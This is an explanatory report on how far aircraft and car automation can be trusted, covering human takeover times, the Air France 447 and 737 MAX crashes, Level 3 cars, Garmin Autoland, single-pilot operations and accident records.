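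Waymo's pause on 23 November deserves to be treated like a cancelled flight, which people don't take as evidence that airliners are unsafe. A careful human driver who followed the city's advice would also have stayed at home. The pause on 18 November came after cars were already stuck, so it limited the damage but also showed that the cars couldn't handle some conditions. Reducing the fleet before the pause probably kept some cars out of trouble. Waymo has not said how many it withdrew or how many of the rest got stuck, so outsiders can't tell how well this worked.

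An airline can cancel a flight before departure, and flights already under way have fuel and an alternate airport. A robotaxi company has to get its cars off the streets while those streets are flooding. If an average passenger still has ten minutes to travel and the depot is 20 minutes away, the company needs at least half an hour's warning. If it relied on official alerts, it had less warning than that in the Atlanta storm. The company could reduce the warning it needs by choosing places on high ground where cars can wait, as airlines choose alternate airports, and updating the list as the water rises.

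Airlines and robotaxi companies also stop for different reasons. Wind or flooding that closes a runway stops even aircraft with two experienced pilots on board. Human taxi drivers, however, could continue when Waymo stopped on 18 November, though not always safely. In Atlanta, a human-driven Uber eventually picked up Knudsen. This shows a difference in ability between robotaxis and human drivers, even if some of the drivers would have been wiser to stop.

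Pausing a robotaxi service does not necessarily remove the risk. A passenger on a cancelled flight usually waits for a later one, but someone who cannot get a robotaxi may drive or call a human driver and travel through the same storm. Waymo's crash figures leave out those journeys because they cover only the weather in which its cars were operating. A fair comparison would have to leave those storms out of the figures for human drivers too.

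## Can a person take over in time?

When a flood stops a Waymo car, nobody on board is expected to drive it out. Airliners, and nearly all privately owned cars with any automation, depend on a person who can take over. Accidents and experiments show that this person usually takes the controls within a few seconds. They can take much longer to work out what has gone wrong, and some crews and drivers never do.

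### What the rules assume about people

When an aircraft manufacturer counts on pilots to correct a failure, the FAA wants it to consider what information they will have, how complicated the action is, and how long they will take to respond. The action also has to appear in the flight manual.

An accepted action then enters the analysis as if it always worked, which can hide a large risk. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots corrected it. If the analysis assumes that they will, the failure can count as "major", and its rate is acceptable. But if one crew in 1,000 got the correction wrong:

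1 in 100,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 100 million per flight hour.

That is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

The FAA has some reason to be confident that airline pilots can take over in time. Airlines select their pilots, put at least two in the cockpit and keep testing them. In early 2009, for example, a junior Air France copilot completed a ground course, a training session and a flight check within three weeks. A car driver typically passes one road test, often as a teenager, and never has to show how they would handle a failure.

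### Air France Flight 447

That copilot was at the controls of an Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

- **0 seconds:** the autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose.
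- **11 seconds:** the other pilot says "we've lost the speeds".
- **46 seconds:** the stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying keeps raising the nose, and the aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet.
- **1 minute 37 seconds:** the captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.
- **4 minutes 23 seconds:** the recording ends. Everyone on board died.

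In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying had taken over at once, but he kept raising the nose.

The original fault, an incorrect speed on the left-hand display, lasted only 29 seconds. Pilots who lose their airspeed readings are supposed to hold a nose angle and engine power known to be safe, which in steady cruise means changing very little. Neither copilot called for that procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

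The warnings also became misleading. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds were so low that the computers treated them as invalid. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. BEA's records show that each had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. But according to AVweb, the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where thin air makes the aircraft handle differently. So their general experience was a poor guide to how they would handle this emergency.

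### The 737 MAX

Boeing also expected pilots to quickly solve a problem created by MCAS, the flight control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. Before Lion Air Flight 610, a repair shop miscalibrated a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air, and an airline mechanic did not notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

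ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise such a failure within one second and react within three more. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) adds that Boeing expected them to notice the trim wheel turning in the cockpit or the controls becoming heavy. If the nose-down commands continued, Boeing expected pilots to follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim, the motor the software was using.

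The pilots on three flights responded differently:

| Flight | First correction | Electric trim switched off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lion Air, 28 October 2018** | After about 8 seconds | After 3 minutes 40 seconds | Landed safely |
| **Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018** | After about 8 seconds | Never | Crashed after 11 minutes; 189 deaths |
| **Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019** | After about 12 seconds | Soon after the second nose-down command, but apparently switched on again | Crashed after 6 minutes; 157 deaths |

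The eight-second figures come from NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The first two crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault, but the earlier crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. After landing, that crew's captain did not record the continuous stall warning or the procedure that solved the problem. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists this omission among the official contributing factors because the next crew and the mechanics needed the information.

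On Flight 610, the captain corrected the software's commands more than 20 times in about six minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, and started reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked him to carry out its memorised steps. The captain then handed over the controls without explaining how much he had been correcting. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft crashed a minute later.

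The first officer's choice of checklist made sense, because the faulty sensor had also set off a stall warning and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had left all of these warnings out of its simulator tests. The test pilots had felt the nose go down with no alarms to distract them, so the tests gave little indication of how long a crew would take to find the cause while several warnings were going off.

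Boeing also had evidence that its assumption was too optimistic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, because a November 2018 FAA directive had described the symptoms and the procedure, but they carried out the procedure late and at high speed. After they switched off the electric trim, the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines also stayed at take-off power, and that the crew eventually could not overcome the nose-down commands.

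### What regulators changed

BEA called for better initial and recurrent training after the Air France crash, according to Flying's *The Final Chapter*. In 2013 the FAA required US airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The FAA was also responding to another stall accident, near Buffalo in February 2009, after which Congress had ordered new training.

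Changes to aircraft design went further after the MAX crashes. Shepardson (2019) reports that the revised software compares two sensors, tolerates a difference of less than 5.5 degrees between them, and can act only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Training changed too. One pilot described the original retraining to Quartz as "an iPad lesson for an hour", whereas the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again after the crashes.

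The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document pilot response times clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessments asks them to do so. Clear documentation makes unrealistic assumptions easier to challenge, but assessments that follow the guidance still assume that an accepted pilot response is certain to happen.

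Congress also required new airliner designs after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps pilots decide what to deal with first. It later exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX. In return, Boeing had to add another source of data on the angle of the oncoming air and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

The software change is probably the most valuable of these measures, because in most cases it spares crews from having to diagnose this fault. Better training and alerts help with more kinds of failure, but they still depend on people responding correctly under pressure.

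### Ten seconds' notice in a Level 3 car

Unlike driver assistance, a Level 3 system has to allow for someone who is watching a film.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping regulation that also defines the model driver, the system issues a "transition demand" when the driver has to take over, and keeps driving. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more insistent and add something the driver can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

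The regulation originally limited such systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised this to 130 km/h. At the higher speed:

36.1 metres per second × 10 seconds = 361 metres before braking starts.

Braking at the full 4 m/s² would take another nine seconds and 163 metres.

The ten seconds do not apply in every emergency. After a severe failure, the system may begin stopping the car immediately. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or steer by itself, since no driver could put down a phone in time to avoid a car that has just cut in.

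The system also has to check that the driver is available, using at least two kinds of evidence from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If the driver responds to a demand to take over by holding the wheel, the system hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but not one who is looking at the road and doesn't know why they need to take over.

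### How long drivers need

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of takeovers, most of them in driving simulators. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the warning included a sound or vibration.

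A safe system has to accommodate the slowest drivers as well as the average one. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, but the slowest response took 25.7 seconds. Some drivers would presumably have been quicker in an emergency.

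*When Robots Take the Wheel* (Gottlieb, 2018) cites similar takeover times of five to eight seconds in research from Virginia Tech and up to 17 seconds in a study by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Most of these measurements stop when the driver touches the controls or starts to steer or brake, which is weak evidence that the driver understands the traffic.

Zhenji Lu and colleagues tested people's understanding of traffic separately, by showing 34 people animated scenes lasting one to 20 seconds and asking them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements became more accurate with up to about seven to 12 seconds of viewing. Their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who steers after three seconds may therefore know that a car is in the next lane but not how fast it is approaching.

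Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after taking over. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, this took about 35 to 40 seconds from when the automation switched off.

By these measures, ten seconds is enough for most people to respond, barely enough for them to understand a busy road, and too little for them to drive smoothly. A handover works best if the system alerts the driver early, on a quiet stretch of road, and can stop the car safely if the driver doesn't respond. Real drivers may do worse than the people in these studies, who knew that researchers were watching and had used the automation for minutes instead of months.

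In a later meta-analysis of 51 experiments, Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia found that the displays and messages tried so far to give drivers more information during the handover did not improve takeovers. Drivers did worse if their previous activity used the same abilities as driving, such as looking and steering. There was weak evidence that they also did worse with a shorter warning.

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

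Few drivers have been able to use a Level 3 system. In February 2026, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered one, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h and cost about €6,000. BMWBlog reports that it did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

BMW dropped its Level 3 option from the revised 7 Series that spring. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW and Mercedes both found the technology expensive and useful in too few situations. Mercedes's system had reached 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) expected the company to remove it from the revised S-Class and EQS. S&P Global also notes that Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

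China has approved two Level 3 automated models, from Changan's Deepal brand and BAIC's Arcfox. Neither is for sale to private buyers, according to Sina Auto's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026), an automatically generated summary. Designated companies operate them on specified roads, at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively.

Other projects had not reached customers by early December 2026:

- **BYD** had a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).
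- **Volkswagen** was testing in the Chinese city of Hefei. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, stresses that the permit does not allow sales.
- **Changan** expected mass production in 2027, Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026) reports.
- **General Motors** planned to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

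In early December 2026, private buyers probably could not order a new Level 3 car, apart from any unsold older models. BMW blamed weak demand. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the handover problem was also "managed rather than solved". The two explanations are connected because a carmaker can make handovers safer by restricting the system to slow traffic in good weather, but few people want to pay for such a limited system.

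Mercedes is now putting more effort into driver assistance. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but requires them to be ready to take over at all times. The car does more than BMW's Level 3 system did, and at more than twice the speed, but the driver no longer gets ten seconds' notice before having to take over.

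### Drivers who stop watching

Google tried this arrangement in 2012. It let employees use its prototype cars for the freeway part of their commutes, told them to watch the road and warned them that cameras would film them. Gottlieb reports that one employee turned around to look for a laptop on the back seat while the car was going 65 mph. Google then gave up on freeway driver assistance and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

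Investigators have found similar behaviour in crashes involving Tesla Autopilot. In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla went under a truck's trailer. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and it had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long.

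In 2018 a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and accelerated towards a concrete barrier. The driver did not brake or steer away, and the NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

NHTSA later examined 956 crashes in which Tesla Autopilot was allegedly in use. In April 2024 it reported that 211 of them were frontal collisions that an attentive driver had enough time to avoid or make less severe. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in about half of those 211 crashes, and in 59 it had been visible for at least five seconds. That is more time than many people need to take over in a simulator, but these drivers had received no alert to look up.

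Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. By the following April, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update and had opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Crash records show that some drivers don't supervise the car even when told to. They can't be used to estimate how common inattention is, because they leave out the times when a driver was paying attention and nothing happened.

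### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

People are bad at monitoring automation, because it is hard to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the automation now does the ordinary work that used to provide that practice. The operator also needs to know what the system is doing at that moment, which someone who had been controlling it by hand would already know. Because automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, the person who takes over needs more skill than usual.

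Better automation can therefore make takeovers worse. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, told Gottlieb that pilots' loss of skill "gets worse as automation gets more reliable".

The usual proposed solutions are training, monitoring and better alerts. Airline pilots are the best evidence for training. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The results only partly support Bainbridge's argument about manual skills, but they support it well for diagnosis, which is where the Air France and Lion Air crews failed.

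Training can also be too predictable. In an earlier study, Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots did well when these emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but less well when they came unexpectedly. Airlines can vary their exercises, but they cannot rehearse every combination of faults.

Monitoring can keep drivers' eyes on the road without making them ready to act. Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept them looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

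Drivers may also learn to satisfy the attention monitor without watching the road more closely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who used Tesla Autopilot for a month and received nearly 3,900 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. In later weeks, they responded to warnings faster, so fewer escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road.

The argument that a person can take over in time is more convincing for pilots than for drivers. An airline can require months of training, and a second pilot can notice a mistake, which is one argument against flying airliners with a single pilot. Pilots in cruise also tend to have more time to respond. A carmaker cannot train its customers to that level, but it can build a car that stops safely when the driver does not respond.

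## Can aircraft automation handle an emergency without a pilot?

Some aircraft can end a flight safely by themselves if the pilot collapses, much as a Level 3 car can end a trip when its driver fails to respond. More than 2,500 aircraft, from single-engine propeller planes to small business jets, can choose an airport and land there. Airliners automate only parts of the emergency response. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could not show that an airliner with one pilot in the cockpit would be as safe as one with two.

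### Emergency functions already in use

If an aircraft at 35,000 feet suddenly loses cabin pressure, people on board typically have 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they can no longer act sensibly. An ordinary autopilot can make this worse by holding the selected altitude while the pilot passes out. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* describes a business jet that flew on autopilot for nearly two hours in 2023 before crashing and killing four people. The NTSB concluded that a loss of pressure had probably incapacitated the pilot.

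Automatic emergency descent brings the aircraft down to an altitude where people can breathe. Like every other function in this table except the last, it handles one part of an emergency and leaves the rest to the crew.

| Function | What starts it | What it does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic emergency descent** | Loss of cabin pressure | Descends to a safer altitude | Find the cause, choose an airport and land |
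| **Automatic collision response** | An instruction from the collision avoidance system while the autopilot is on | Climbs or descends as instructed | Monitor the manoeuvre and tell the controller |
| **Glide guidance in single-engine aircraft** | The pilot, after the engine loses power | Helps the pilot reach an airport within range | Land |
| **Garmin Emergency Autoland** | A button, an unresponsive pilot or a lasting loss of pressure | Flies to an airport, lands and stops | Keep the runway clear and help the people on board |

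Garmin, a US maker of cockpit electronics, won its first approval for Autoland in May 2020. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 15 aircraft models now offer it, and that the first twin-engine jets joined them in 2026. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) and The Air Current, both aviation news outlets, describe how it works:

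1. **Activation.** Anyone on board can press a guarded button. The system also starts if the pilot stops responding to repeated prompts, or after an automatic emergency descent has been running for some time.
2. **First moments.** The autopilot and autothrottle hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if high ground is near, while the computer works out where to go.
3. **Choice of airport.** The computer compares runway length and surface, wind, rain and the fuel on board. It plans the route using stored maps of terrain and obstacles, and weather reports that arrive by satellite.
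4. **Radio calls.** The transponder sends the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice announces the landing on the emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency, and the cockpit screens tell passengers what is happening and how to talk to controllers.
5. **Landing.** The aircraft follows satellite navigation to the runway, lowers its flaps and landing gear, and raises its nose just before touchdown.
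6. **Shutdown.** It brakes to a stop on the runway and switches off the engines.

Autoland does not need the radio beam that guides an airliner down in fog, so it can use many smaller airports. But it cannot break off a bad approach and try again, and nobody aboard is able to fly the aircraft, so controllers have to keep the runway clear.

### Two conscious pilots over Colorado

Garmin's Autoland first engaged in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, though it was not quite the kind of emergency Garmin had designed it for. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The automatic descent engaged, followed by Autoland, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

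AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the synthetic voice announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although neither pilot was incapacitated. One of them reported the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but they could not switch to another frequency without cancelling Autoland. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, and cleared the King Air to land on any runway. It landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

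The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland on and were ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing above mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could not switch off only part of the system. The flight manual allows Autoland only when the pilot is incapacitated, but the company cited the captain's authority to depart from the rules in an emergency.

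The flight is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme, in difficult weather and after an unplanned activation. It provides little evidence of how often Autoland would work, because even a system that failed half the time could easily succeed on its first use. The pilots could also have corrected a mistake, so the flight did not test Autoland in the situation it was made for, where no pilot can take over.

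It did expose a weakness in the design. Garmin had worried about frightened passengers touching the controls and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want, such as a choice of radio frequency. The false announcement also misled controllers about who could fly the aircraft.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes the FAA as saying it was investigating. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB seems to have published findings by early December 2026. Daleo's (2026) *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* reports that the King Air landing was still the only recorded real-world activation of Autoland in mid-October.

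### Why a last resort faces an easier test

Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that Autoland would have been too expensive for small aircraft if it had needed to meet the one-in-a-billion standard and carry as many backups as an airliner's automatic landing system. Garmin argued that Autoland would take over only after the crew was incapacitated, when the chances of survival were already low. The FAA and EASA generally accepted this argument, although neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements were relaxed.

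The argument is easiest to follow with some round numbers. Suppose the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft then always crashes. Add a system that fails in one emergency out of 100:

1 in 1 million × 1 in 100 = 1 in 100 million per flight hour.

The system has prevented 99% of those crashes. But if it landed every flight in place of the pilot, the same failure rate would mean one failed landing in every 100 flights.

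If the pilot is incapacitated and the aircraft can't land itself, a passenger may be able to prevent a crash. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest. Still, few people would choose to rely on a passenger to land. Regulators also have to consider the harm an emergency system could do when nobody needs it, for instance by taking control from a healthy pilot at low altitude.

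Able pilots change the comparison. Suppose crews began to use Autoland whenever a flight became difficult, say once in 10,000 hours, and could not rescue the aircraft when it failed:

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100 = 1 in 1 million per flight hour.

This equals the original risk from a pilot's collapse. A crew that watches closely should prevent many of those crashes, but only if it knows the system's limits. The Air Current found that the King Air's flight manual did not mention that Autoland cannot go around, and that it was unclear whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who monitor Autoland.

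Wider use of emergency automation is likely, judging by the history of aircraft parachutes. Cirrus, which makes small aircraft with a parachute for the whole plane, credits the parachute with saving 270 lives. Other pilots criticised some who used it when they could conceivably have landed by hand, but its use is now normal.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can sleep. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, which could reduce the number of pilots on these flights.

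EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to compare leaving one pilot alone at the controls with normal two-pilot flying. They reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study failures. In the design they tested, a pilot could be alone for up to 150 minutes. Europe already allows one pilot to nap during cruise, but only for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

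*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the risks of flying with one pilot during cruise (eMCOs) or for the whole flight (SiPOs). An aircraft would have to detect when the lone pilot became ill or confused. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, detection took an average of 90 seconds. No single instrument can yet detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can monitor a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may stop this from working. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be far too late, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

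Tiredness was a more common problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping colleague cannot take over immediately either. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The crews in the experiment dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but this is weak evidence that sleep inertia does not matter, because there were few participants and the rested pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder to handle, because the sleeper might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

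The lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In the A350 experiment, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport during a passenger's medical emergency and corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no general substitute for a second pilot's judgement. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the lone pilot would have to stay seated for longer than that.

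The researchers concluded that nobody could currently show that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. They did not show that one-pilot cruise must always be more dangerous, because manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems meant to solve these problems. EASA likewise limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. It now wants proof that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flying before it considers smaller crews. This order is sensible because a second pilot can cover for a new system that fails, as a safety driver does in a robotaxi test.

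### A single pilot from gate to gate

The medical limits for airline pilots already depend on having a second pilot. Under the "1% rule", a pilot's chance of sudden incapacitation should be no more than about 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The calculation behind it assumes that 10% of flight time is critical, mostly near the ground, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in 1% of the cases that occur then:

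1 in 1 million × 10% × 1% = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

If nobody else on board can fly, the pilot's incapacitation in cruise also becomes critical. The automation would have to detect the problem and land safely in 999 of 1,000 cases to reach the same figure.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident figures from the 1980s that suggest how much the second pilot has mattered. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Automation has improved since then, but to replace the second pilot it would have to recover the aircraft when the only pilot is incapacitated.

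Less obvious problems may be far more common. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness, so the figure is a poor estimate of danger. Even so, a system that only detects an unconscious pilot would probably miss most of what a colleague notices.

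To survive the loss of its only pilot during take-off, an aircraft would need to detect the loss almost instantly, then either stop on the runway or climb away, find an airport and land. The researchers point out that this would be nearly autonomous flight. It would leave the pilot with the monitoring role that Bainbridge warned about.

A second pilot on the ground could help, but only while the radio link worked and nobody interfered with it. If every flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would still be paying for two pilots per flight. If one ground pilot watched several flights, they could all need help at once in a storm, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

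### The manufacturers and the unions

*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists pilots' associations and manufacturers, including Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, in the study's consultation group. The manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already do most of the routine work in cruise, and that one pilot is already left alone at the controls while the other naps or uses the toilet. Airbus's aims for a one-pilot cockpit include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and catching errors. Longer breaks could also leave pilots better rested for landing, though the study could not establish whether they would.

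The savings are also uncertain. The researchers expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

Pilots' unions in Europe and North America campaign to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit at all times. They argue that the second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if a colleague collapses. In the survey, pilots also worried that one person could not cope with the workload during a difficult take-off or landing. Both unions and manufacturers have a financial interest in the outcome, but on present evidence the unions have the better argument about safety, because manufacturers have yet to show that their systems can do the second pilot's tasks as well as a person.

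A pilot can also cause the emergency. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai airliner plunged from more than 30,000 feet on its way to Tel Aviv. According to *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent* (Cornwell and Obeid, The Irish Times, 2026), Israeli officials accused the co-pilot of stabbing the captain in an attempt to bring the aircraft down. The article also reports that passengers intervened and reserve crew who happened to be on board landed it. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

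One-pilot cruise would leave one pilot alone at the controls for hours at a time. Automation designed to take over when a pilot collapses would not necessarily stop one who was trying to crash the aircraft, because a healthy pilot can normally switch it off. Automation that the pilot could not override could prevent a deliberate crash, but it could also prevent a well-meaning pilot from correcting a computer's mistake.

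### No pilot on board

Companies that want to remove the pilot from the aircraft cannot use Garmin's argument, because their automation would fly every trip. Reliable Robotics, a US company, is developing a system that handles taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing for the Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop that often carries cargo. The company told The Air Current that it is designing the system to meet the normal safety requirements for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing.

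The plan is to start with a pilot on board and later move that pilot to the ground. The remote pilot would be responsible for the flight and decide what to do in an emergency. If the radio link failed, the aircraft would have to follow a procedure agreed in advance and land by itself. This fits existing aviation law, under which one identifiable person is expected to be in command.

US regulators have moved faster on smaller aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for uncrewed aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly beyond their operators' sight. A loaded Caravan weighs several times as much, so the proposed rules would not cover it.

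China has gone furthest in approving passenger aircraft that fly without a pilot on board. Its regulator approved the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless air taxi, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two companies to operate the aircraft. The EH216-S flies short preset routes while staff monitor it from the ground. In the United States, Boeing's subsidiary Wisk has been seeking approval for a pilotless four-seat air taxi. Each of its ground supervisors would monitor several aircraft. Wisk's American competitors Joby and Archer designed their first air taxis to carry a pilot.

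The pilot is easier to replace on a short flight, because the aircraft can land soon after a fault. The channel in the earlier examples fails once in 100,000 hours. If an air taxi has two of these channels and loses one five minutes from a landing site, the chance of losing the other on the way is about 1 in 1.2 million, compared with 1 in 33,000 for an airliner three hours from an airport. But the air taxi still needs enough battery power to get there and a clear place to land, and its operator has to arrange both before take-off.

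## What do the safety records show, and should roads adopt aviation's rules?

Airlines, which still put two pilots in the cockpit, have a fatal accident about once in 5.6 million flights. Waymo's driverless cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers on similar streets. Both records are good, but they come mostly from ordinary trips, so they provide little evidence of how automation handles a rare emergency.

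### Airline accidents

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average. The Air India crash and the collision near Reagan National Airport accounted for 77% of those deaths.

Longer periods are more informative because one crash can dominate a single year's figures. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, the recent rate is one fatal accident per 14 million flight hours. The British regulators who derived the one-in-a-billion limit started from a rate of about one severe accident per million hours.

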